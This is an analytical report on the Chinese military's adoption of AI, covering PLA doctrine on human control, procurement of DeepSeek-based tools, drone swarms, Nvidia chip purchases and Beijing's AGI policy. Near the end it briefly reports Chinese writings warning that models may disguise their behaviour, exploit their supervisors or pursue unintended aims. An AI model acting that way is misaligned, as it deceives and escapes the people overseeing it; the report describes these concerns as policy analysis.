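Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the decision loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the machine acts within limits they set earlier, and nobody intervenes.

Suppose software proposes 40 strikes in ten minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one. An officer in the loop checks 20, and the other 20 wait. With the officer on the loop, all 40 can go ahead, but the officer has checked only half. If the software proposes 400, 95% can go ahead unchecked, even though the rules still put a person on the loop.

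PLA writers do not always make clear how much they want AI to do without a commander's approval. The *PLA Daily* article of New Year's Eve 2024 favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week reported from the same article that machines should analyze and suggest while commanders make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors in systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The first description could allow AI to fire without further approval, which the second would rule out. Iida says PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making", a phrase that does not specify whether AI would need that approval.

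The defense ministry has been firmer in public. On March 11, 2026, its spokesman Jiang Bin said that humans must keep the lead in military AI, and objected to letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. He was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so his remarks are better evidence of China's diplomatic position than of the rules inside a Chinese headquarters.

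### A year of *PLA Daily*

Takagi surveyed *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 and found that 132 of them (36%) mentioned intelligentization or military AI. Forty discussed using AI to help make decisions, 27 discussed its use in unmanned weapons, 14 in cognitive operations and ten in understanding the battlefield. Decision support was the most discussed use, and it is also the one PLA writers most want to keep under human control.

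Some of these writers expected AI to take over command in phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model which past wars resemble the present one. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, fires and whole operations. Eventually, AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. Those who thought the last phase likely argued that AI might well surpass most commanders, since a language model had beaten 90% of candidates on the US bar exam. They also cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, as a sign that AI could learn to fight without studying human wars.

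The comparisons with the bar exam and AlphaZero are both limited. A bar exam has no opponent who changes the questions. AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go, so every game it played against itself was a real game, but a simulated war is only as accurate as its designers' guesses about how the enemy fights.

Other writers in the sample were more cautious. They noted that language models couldn't recognize their own errors or update themselves in real time, and some wrote that humans would dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI" but is betting on it anyway, because it hopes to fight a new kind of war under its own rules. One argument for the bet is that a new form of war might eliminate today's difficulties, as motor cars eliminated London's horse manure problem. But bad data is a problem with AI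 itself, so moving to AI-based warfare wouldn't eliminate it.

Takagi counts how many articles discuss each use of AI, but not how many discuss its limits. His survey is good evidence that the PLA's newspaper printed serious warnings in 2023, but it doesn't show how common they were or whether the people who buy weapons read them.

### What Chinese experts listed as obstacles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a more technical CSET study, examined 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, defense-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the others gave no affiliation.

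Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. They considered existing AI "weak", suited to narrow tasks with clear boundaries but poor at handling abstract ideas and reasoning independently. They also doubted that soldiers would trust a system that couldn't explain its advice or that might fail when conditions changed.

The experts worried as much about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others complained that the services couldn't easily share their data. The experts also criticized Chinese sensors, data links that were too slow or easy to jam, and the lack of technical standards. Testing was a problem for both individual drones and swarms, since a drone that passes its own test can still fail in a swarm.

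Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of weakness, because criticizing the PLA openly can damage a Chinese author's career. This approach is reasonable but probably overcounts weaknesses. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, described Chinese sensors as inferior and then asked for a policy to fund companies that develop sensor materials. Bresnick's search also paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability" but not with "command", so the results are a better guide to worries about weapons and crises than about headquarters work.

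### Which obstacles have eased?

The complaint that AI can't reason is now the most outdated. Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, and models have since become much better at reasoning. They have also eased part of the data problem, because a model already trained on general text and images needs fewer military examples to learn a new task.

A July 2026 report in *PLA Daily* by Xu Xiaolong describes this work in an unnamed unit, where a team builds software for exercises. The engineers first trained a large model on public data. It ran fast but made large errors about the area that weapons would cover. Accuracy rose sharply after they replaced the public data with training records and field surveys that carried exact coordinates and times. The model also misinterpreted military terms such as "coordination" (协同) and "suppression" (压制). The team fixed this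 by adjusting the model and testing it repeatedly on tactical scenarios.

One engineer spent a week writing a program to allocate transport, but its answers didn't match what units needed. She then rode with a supply unit for several days and learned that allocation depends not only on distance but also on factors such as weather, vehicle type and how much each soldier carries. The new version offers several plans within minutes, while a few staff officers used to need days to produce one.

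Xu's report gives no error rates, and an army newspaper has a strong incentive to report success. Still, the failures are specific enough to be believable, and they match Bresnick's list. Better data and contact with users fixed them, without any breakthrough in AI. The team refuses to use ready-made models because it fears a back door into secret data, but a unit that builds its own system may fall behind the best commercial ones.

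There has been less progress on other obstacles. RAND's review found that researchers were still working hard on communication links in 2024 and 2025, and there is little public evidence that the PLA has solved its problems with common standards or testing.

### What better models do not fix

Several of Bresnick's experts pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and so lacked combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than war, and the people who design them decide what the enemy does. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter published by NBR, an American research institute on Asia, discusses simulation as a way to make up for missing experience. Officers can practice in simulations, but the PLA can't learn from them which of its assumptions about American or Taiwanese forces are false. A *PLA Daily*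 article of November 3, 2026 calls for forces to learn from combat during the war itself, but those lessons would come too late for the first days of fighting.

Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that sound right. Chinese writers cited by Takagi warned of this in 2023, saying that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data. If a plan contains 200 factual statements, such as the depth of a harbor or the range of a radar, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole plan is free of errors is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, assuming the errors are independent. At 99.9% accuracy the chance rises to 82%, but nearly one plan in five would still contain an error that an officer has to find.

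Deception is harder to deal with because the enemy adapts. A hypothetical program flags 95% of real missile launchers and mistakes 20% of decoys for real ones. In an exercise with ten launchers and ten decoys, it flags 11.5 targets on average, and 83% of them are real. If the enemy in a war puts out 90 decoys alongside ten launchers, the same program flags 27.5 targets on average, and only 35% are real. An enemy who learns how the program recognizes launchers can build better decoys and reduce that share further.

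Xu and Yang warned in *PLA Daily* (2020) that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when an enemy poisons that data, and that many AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with each other. A *PLA Daily* article of November 5, 2026 observed that AI had embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. This applies to decoys, because a commander can see that a photograph is blurred but may not know that two-thirds of the launchers on a clean digital map are inflatable.

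### The "five incapables"

The division of labor assumes that the humans can do their part. For about a decade the PLA has said that some of its officers have "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent, make an operational decision, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Blasko, a retired US Army officer who studies the PLA, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that such slogans begin as full sentences and shrink to a formula, which readers who don't know it may skip as propaganda.

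AI could help with each failing, though never completely.

| Failing | Where AI could help | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the situation | Combine reports into one picture | Notice when the picture is wrong |
| Understanding intent | Check a plan against written orders | Know which order matters more when two conflict |
| Making a decision | List options with their odds | Choose one and answer for it |
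| Deploying forces | Work out routes, timing and weapons | Decide what to risk and what to hold back |
| Handling the unexpected | Revise a plan quickly | Recognize a case the software has never met |

AI helps most with deploying forces, which is largely calculation, and least with unexpected situations, where the officer lacks experience and the software lacks relevant data. An officer who can't judge a situation also can't tell when the software is wrong about it, and will probably accept its recommendations. The experts Bresnick cites warned about this tendency, called automation bias. AI could therefore make the five incapables harder to notice without correcting them.

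The slogan is rough evidence, because it refers to "some" officers without a number and leaders use it to push units to train harder. A decade of more demanding exercises may have reduced the problem.

### Why rules come before algorithms

*军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms") argues that a technical advantage doesn't turn into fighting ability by itself. The history of the tank illustrates this. Takagi notes that in 1940 the French had more and better tanks than the Germans but used them to support infantry, while Germany built armored divisions around them. For AI, the equivalent of an armored division would include rules on who may approve a strike, what a drone does when its link fails, and which data format every service must use.

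Long, Yin and Sun (2026) make a similar case in *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, a *PLA Daily* explainer for the troops on "advanced combat power". They define such power as a combination of theory, technology, organization and people. They write that unmanned weapons still rely on people, who are in the rear instead of at the front. Their example of good organization is an exercise in early 2026 in which the amphibious assault ship *Hainan* merged intelligence from the army, air force and Rocket Force into one picture of the battlefield, which took agreement between the services as much as sophisticated software.

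The engineers in Xu's report learned the same thing from a failed attempt. One group added algorithms to an old command system, but the units testing it disliked it because it was clumsy and slow. The group then dropped the old design. In a later exercise, the new system connected an isolated scout team directly to a firing unit dozens of kilometers away, which destroyed the target as soon as the scouts found it.

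### Will AI centralize command?

A scout team that calls in fire directly bypasses several headquarters. In the PLA this matters politically as well as tactically, because the party's political commissars share authority with commanders and its committees make the major decisions. Foreign analysts disagree about how AI will affect this arrangement.

One view is that AI will let Beijing command more from the center. Analysts at CSBA, a Washington defense think tank, write that intelligentization "clearly seeks to build a highly centralized" decision process, and that an enemy could attack this process because it is centralized. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, connects this to Xi's purges of senior officers. It interprets the purges as a sign of distrust in human commanders, and the turn to AI as a sign of hope that machines will make up for them. The essay draws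 on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to June 2026, about 57,000 of which deal with AI, command or party control. These articles can show what the party tells its soldiers, but not Xi's motives for buying AI. NBR also raises the possibility that the leadership will use AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers.

The opposite view is that the party's distrust will slow adoption. Fast AI is most useful when someone near the fighting can act on its advice, but leaders who won't delegate decisions to a colonel may not delegate them to software either. NBR lists political risk among the obstacles, along with bias, unreliability, and shortages of data and talent.

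Chinese texts support both sides. Zhang and Meng's many thinking nodes are hard to reconcile with CSBA's "clearly". But a headquarters can distribute analysis without giving up authority, and seeing everything its units see also lets it give them more orders. In October 2026 a *PLA Daily* article on "flexible command" (柔性指挥) called for agile headquarters and "dynamic authorization" (动态授权), which presumably means widening or narrowing a unit's powers as the battle changes. The article made both conditional on centralized, unified command.

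Centralized command also depends on honest reports. FPRI (2025), a foreign-policy institute in Philadelphia, warns that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders, which may give Beijing a false sense of readiness. Suppose 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work, and three levels of headquarters each report 10% more than they were told. Beijing receives a figure of about 80, and an AI that plans with it will count on 20 vehicles that don't work. Sensors in the vehicles could report the true figure directly, but officers probably wouldn't welcome sensors that would expose them.

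The two views differ most over what happens when the enemy cuts the links to headquarters. Central control then fails, and people or machines at the front have to act alone. The party may find it easier to give machines that freedom than junior officers, since it can set a machine's limits in advance and a machine has no political ambitions. If so, the PLA could end up giving its drones considerable autonomy while still supervising its lieutenants closely. The best test would be exercises in which units lose contact with headquarters, provided outsiders could find out how the machines and lieutenants acted afterward.

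## What AI is the PLA buying and fielding?

The PLA buys many kinds of AI, mostly through small contracts. Most of the published examples do a single job, such as recognizing ships, translating speech or simulating drones. Since early 2025, PLA units have also been requesting general-purpose language models, especially those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which contractors adapt for military work. None of the requests described in the main procurement studies is for AGI.

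This evidence supports only limited conclusions. A request for bids shows that a unit wants a product, and a contract award shows that it has chosen a supplier, but the product may still fail. A demonstration shows that a system works under conditions its makers chose. Reports from ordinary units come closest to showing real use, but they appear in official media, which have a reason to report success.

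### Who sells AI to the PLA

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the broadest public study of the PLA's AI contracts. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded from January 2023 to December 2024. 3,789 organizations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly 0.1% of Chinese military spending over the two years. But the study leaves out secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones.

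The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a rise of 16%, but by their counts it is 20%. CSET's earlier baseline, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020, but it included purchases by state-owned defense companies as well as the PLA, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two totals.

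McFaul and colleagues did not count the contracts by task, so their data can't show what share went to targeting or logistics. They also defined AI broadly enough to include some virtual reality platforms, data collection and factory robots. The contracts they describe still give an idea of the range of AI the PLA is buying.

| Supplier | What the PLA bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering (state-owned) | System for gathering and using large amounts of data | $5.1 million |
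| PIESAT, a satellite-data company | Data analysis and AI system | $572,622 |
| PIESAT | Simulator for drone training | $222,111 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Decision system that combines human and machine control | About $167,000 |
| iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company | Speech processing and translation | Not given |
| Harbin Engineering University | Software that replans missions for underwater drone swarms | Not given |

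Many of the sellers are fairly new companies, as Beijing has long wanted. Its policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合) aims to move technology, staff and contracts between the civilian economy and the military. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. But the state-owned firms' contracts were more than four times as large on average, so those firms took about 63% of the disclosed money, against 26% for the newer companies. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned electronics company, won 90 contracts.

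Some of the newer companies have ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues relied on what firms say about themselves, and they expect that many have informal or hidden state ties. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts of any firm in this group, belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives owned part of it afterward. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Military-civil fusion has therefore widened the pool of suppliers, but it has not created an arms industry independent of the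 state.

### What PLA units ask for

Requests for bids describe the wanted product in more detail than award notices do. CSET examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years for its study of the PLA's AI "wish list". Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike. Many concerned the sea. PLA units wanted software to recognize submarines by sonar, help torpedoes home in, and predict water temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels. These requests make sense for a military that might have to fight American submarines near Taiwan, and they call for specialized AI.

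One more ambitious request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a set of large models that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. CSET also found requests for software to predict social unrest and political tensions. CSET suggests that the PLA wants such decision aids partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement, which fits the complaint about the "five incapables".

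Most of the budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months after signing, which CSET takes as a sign of trials and prototypes. It found no requests for major weapons. A military that orders many cheap prototypes probably expects most of them to fail. The requests are therefore good evidence of what PLA units want to try, but CSET could not tell whether any of the products worked or went into service.

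### How DeepSeek becomes a military tool

A commercial language model is trained mainly on general text and code, which don't include a PLA depot's stock lists or last night's satellite pictures, so a contractor has to supply that data. The contractor starts with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a contractor can run a copy on a closed military network without sending secrets to the company.

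The next step is often fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the work it will do. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a case from June 2024. Researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, to analyze news and other open sources for military intelligence. They said existing language models hallucinated too much for direct use in this work. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defense institute proposed a more ambitious version that would train a military model on reports from human agents, intercepted signals and satellite data as well as open sources.

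Fine-tuning can teach a model military terms and report formats, but it is a poor way to store facts that change every day. For those, a developer connects the model to a database that it searches before answering. The developer can also connect it to other software, such as a route planner or a ship-recognition program. If an officer asks which ferries in a certain port could carry tanks, the model searches the database, sends a recent satellite picture to the ship-recognition program, and writes a short answer from the two results.

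The product in this example combines a general-purpose language model with a specialized ship-recognition program and may serve a single intelligence office, so an analyst could reasonably count it as either general or specialized AI. A real request from August 2025 is similarly hard to classify. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA unit wanted one DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. A language model can do the first four tasks by itself but would probably need other software to analyze flight paths.

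Such a system can improve each time a company releases a better language model, because the contractor can replace the old model and keep the databases and other software. So the PLA has a reason to want better general-purpose models even if it never thinks about AGI. Better models may take over more of the work of the specialized programs around them. A military that started by buying translation software could end up relying on something close to general AI without having made that a goal.

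Contractors may find military data harder to get than a model. They can download DeepSeek in an afternoon but may wait months for permission to see the files that would make it useful. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote in November 2023 that there was too little text for training models on defense technology, and that state secrets were difficult to use for training.

### How widely does the PLA use DeepSeek?

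Several independent reviews have found that DeepSeek is popular with PLA buyers. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to another Reuters reprint in BusinessWorld, so the number of DeepSeek tenders is less certain than the preference for DeepSeek.

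DeepSeek's models are free to download, so any approved contractor can fill these contracts with a product built on one, and DeepSeek may never learn of it. This is military-civil fusion without any formal transfer, and it would be hard for Beijing or anyone else to prevent.

Intelligence analysis is the PLA's best-documented use of language models. Recorded Future found PLA patent applications for using generative AI to write reports from open sources, process satellite images and extract events from text. It judges that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, because a Chinese defense contractor claims to have supplied a model for that purpose. Recorded Future warns that sellers tend to exaggerate, so the claim is evidence of a likely sale but weak evidence of how well the product works.

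The evidence on planning and command consists mostly of requests. In one document, the PLA requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" among its functions. Training ranges let people safely practice breaking into networks, but the same methods could work on real networks.

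The reports on wargaming and logistics describe AI that is closer to ordinary use. Beijing Magicode, which won three contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and wargames. The Rocket Force brigade's training simulator is similar. In logistics, Xu Xiaolong's engineers built a transport planner, and Wang and colleagues report that PLA warehouses are moving toward full automation. None of these tools has to understand a battle, and they have probably spread first because a mistake in a warehouse does little harm and is easy to notice.

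### The parade and the drone demonstrations

On September 3, 2025, the PLA showed its newest weapons at a military parade in Beijing. They included unmanned ground vehicles, air and sea drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Before the parade, Chinese state media published headlines about the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, gave three examples: unmanned combat systems, simulations used to rehearse the parade, and AI used to register and monitor equipment. The last two are administrative uses, which shows how loosely official media use the term "intelligentization."

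A parade shows that a vehicle exists and that the leadership wants people to see it, but not how much the vehicle does by itself, because that depends on software spectators can't see.

The drone demonstration on state television in January 2026 is somewhat better evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing their control software on real drones, and one operator could direct more than 200. The drones flew in precise formations and could divide up tasks such as watching several targets at once. One person can't steer 200 drones by hand, so the software must do much of the steering. But entertainment companies also fly thousands of drones from one computer by giving each a fixed path in advance. The number of drones per operator doesn't show whether the swarm can pass the harder test of reorganizing itself after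 an enemy shoots down 50 drones and jams the rest.

On March 25, 2026, state television showed another swarm system, Atlas, from launch to the end of its mission. It consists of a command vehicle, a support vehicle and a ground combat vehicle that launches the drones. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reported a CETC research institute's view that China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use of swarms. CETC sells drones and swarm software, so its view is partly advertising. The institute also warned that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat, and that buyers should test whether a swarm can survive, understand its surroundings and plan. The same warning applies to the January demonstration.

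The evidence that ordinary forces use unmanned machines is stronger. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes an August 2026 state television documentary that showed the PLA Air Force using three types of drone to supply intelligence to the army, navy and Rocket Force. In one passage, two aircraft finish their mission and a GJ-3A, an armed reconnaissance drone, takes over tracking. The same month, the China Military Online video *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed army troops training with robot dogs and small drones. But neither video shows how much AI the machines use.

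### Have decisions become faster?

Faster decisions are the main promise of intelligentized warfare, but there is still little evidence for them. In publications up to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found only concepts for using AI to shorten the OODA loop.

Some later reports describe faster strikes. In an exercise in Xu's July 2026 report, for example, a scout team called in fire directly. The Air Force's drones could save time in a similar way by passing what they detect to other services. But in both cases the gain may come mostly from a direct data link, which is informatization rather than intelligentization. Neither report shows AI making or improving a tactical decision.

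DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reported in November that *PLA Daily* writers considered drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital system for sharing a picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubted that the party would let frontline officers decide for themselves. If the analysts are right, better software will not remove the decision bottleneck. RAND's finding therefore seems to hold at the end of 2026, at least for what the PLA has made public.

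### Military laboratories and Nvidia chips

Laboratories need powerful chips to run and adapt large models, and many PLA-linked laboratories want chips from the American company Nvidia, despite US export controls. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or the defense industry were seeking Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the US government has allowed the company to sell to China. They included Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, two of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the military. Both wanted to rent access to H200s. More than 25 universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips.

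Bloomberg found no proof that any of the seven had obtained H200s, and no violations of export controls. Many requests were for small quantities, such as one eight-chip server. An Nvidia spokesperson said it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had more than enough chips of its own. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, replied in effect that one such server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

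Simple arithmetic supports Deng's point about what a small number of chips can do. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning all of it by the usual method takes about eight times as much memory, or 1,120 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the request is about the right size for adapting an existing model.

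An eight-chip server is far too small to build a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are export versions of the H100. Eight similar chips would need about 40 years to do the same training. Requests for such servers are therefore weak evidence that military laboratories are trying to build AGI themselves.

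Other investigations show that some purchases went through. According to a Reuters report summarized by Tom's Hardware, Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, bought a system with eight Nvidia A100s in July 2025, and Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that tracks illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

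The PLA also buys AI chips itself. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 of them. Some tenders failed, so the records don't show how many chips were bought, but the total is hard to reconcile with "a few dozen". In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology agreed to pay about $55 million for a computing cluster with 474 machines, or about $116,000 per machine. At the prices C4ADS found, eight restricted chips alone would cost about $243,000, so the cluster probably doesn't have eight top chips in every machine.

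A chip purchase also doesn't prove an interest in AI. One PLA cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other requests have a medical purpose. Reuters found that the PLA's Air Force Medical University had sought eight H200s to train language models for medical AI and biosurveillance (monitoring for disease outbreaks).

Counting the chips delivered to the PLA can miss much of the computing power available to it, because it can also rent time on chips housed elsewhere. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had signed a framework contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated its own training costs, this would pay for about 1.4 million chip-hours, or half of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. A logistics force is unlikely to spend it all on one large model.

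The PLA also has little reason to train a leading model when it can download one. McFaul and Bresnick note that commercial companies, not the government, seem to be developing China's most capable models. If the PLA ever gets general AI, it will probably come from one of these companies.

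## Is the Chinese state pursuing general AI outside the military?

The Chinese state funds some research on general AI and backs companies that openly want to build it, but its published national targets are about getting people and businesses to use AI. This civilian policy matters to the PLA because the PLA gets most of its language models from civilian companies. Researchers disagree about how much the state itself wants general AI, often drawing opposite conclusions from the same documents.

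### What the AI+ targets count

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its "AI+" plan on August 26, 2025. The plan promotes AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" (CSET's translation) of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, such as software that plans and books a trip, to exceed 70% by 2027. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) adds that the rate should exceed 90% by 2030 and that China should enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

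These percentages don't measure how much of the economy runs on AI or how capable the AI is. The sentence that sets the 2027 target also doesn't specify what the 70% is a share of. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, a newsletter's brief on the plan, interprets it as a usage rate and expects more than 70% of people in China to use such products daily. But if 75 people in a town of 100 own a phone with an AI assistant, 40 have tried the assistant and 15 use it every day, the rate could be 75%, 40% or 15%. If owning such a phone counts as usage, officials could meet the target by waiting for people to replace their phones. None of the three counts requires a better model than those of 2025.

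### The five-year plan and the leaders' statements of 2026

The best evidence of a national interest in AGI is the five-year plan of March 2026. One sentence in the plan encourages work on agents, robots, swarms and models that handle several kinds of data, then calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) reads the term as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. If that is right, the AI+ plan issued seven months earlier did not mention AGI.

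The clause sets no date, budget or measure of success, while the AI+ targets have percentages and deadlines. It is also a small part of the draft's material on AI, which the draft mentioned more than 50 times, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan gives priority to broad deployment, but MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) notes a promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields.

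The State Council combined the aims of better models and wider use at a meeting on June 29, 2026. According to Xinhua, it called for faster work on key technologies and very large computing clusters, and for supporting companies' basic research and "frontier exploration". It also told officials to carry out AI+ and speed up commercial use. The program does not name AGI as the goal.

In July, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). All three spread through the whole economy over decades, and no country won them outright. But Xi also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", a question that did not arise with electricity. Before the legislature adopted the five-year plan, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, had already written in *China's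 next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

### Did the advances of autumn 2026 change the official language?

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials and party writers spoke more strongly about the dangers of AI, but their goals stayed much the same. In September the minister of state security published an essay on six risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers had warned of.

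The strongest statement came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the *Qiushi* article warned that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) might lead AI to pursue aims nobody intended and threaten humanity's survival. According to Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, no Chinese publication of such standing had described this danger in stronger terms. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's own view. Still, a party journal probably would not have published it if everyone in the leadership saw AI as just another technology like electricity.

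The goals changed little. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning commission, said that applications would drive innovation until 2030, Xinhua reported. Wang's priorities were mining, work at heights and disaster rescue. In early December nine ministries announced a program for AI in city government to produce "urban governance agents" by 2030, according to CCTV's *9部门联合部署“人工智能+城市治理”行动 “城市治理智能体”要来了* (2026).

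Xinhua's December 1 review of the month's AI news shows how little the tone had shifted. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Xinhua gave the news one short paragraph in a section on applications, after smart factories, and put "proof" in quotation marks. The review's main theme was that companies now compete on efficiency, cost and specialized uses.

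This continuity covers only a few weeks, and China plans in five-year periods, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing will do in 2027. The vocabulary may be changing faster. On November 5 the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?") by Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a center under the industry ministry. Fan writes 通用人工智能 with the letters "AGI" beside it and discusses models that disguise their behavior or learn to exploit their supervisors, so translating the term as "general-purpose AI" would miss much of Fan's point. But Fan argues for "governable" rather than unlimited generality, which is hardly a call to reach AGI first.

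### The case against a state drive for AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (June 2025) that the story of a US-China race for AI dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He adds that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to profit. Their motives are no evidence about Chinese plans, since people can also profit from true claims.

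Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke give more direct evidence in a September 2025 essay for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. They also write that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of an investment like the Manhattan Project. In their account, Beijing wants AI mainly to help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

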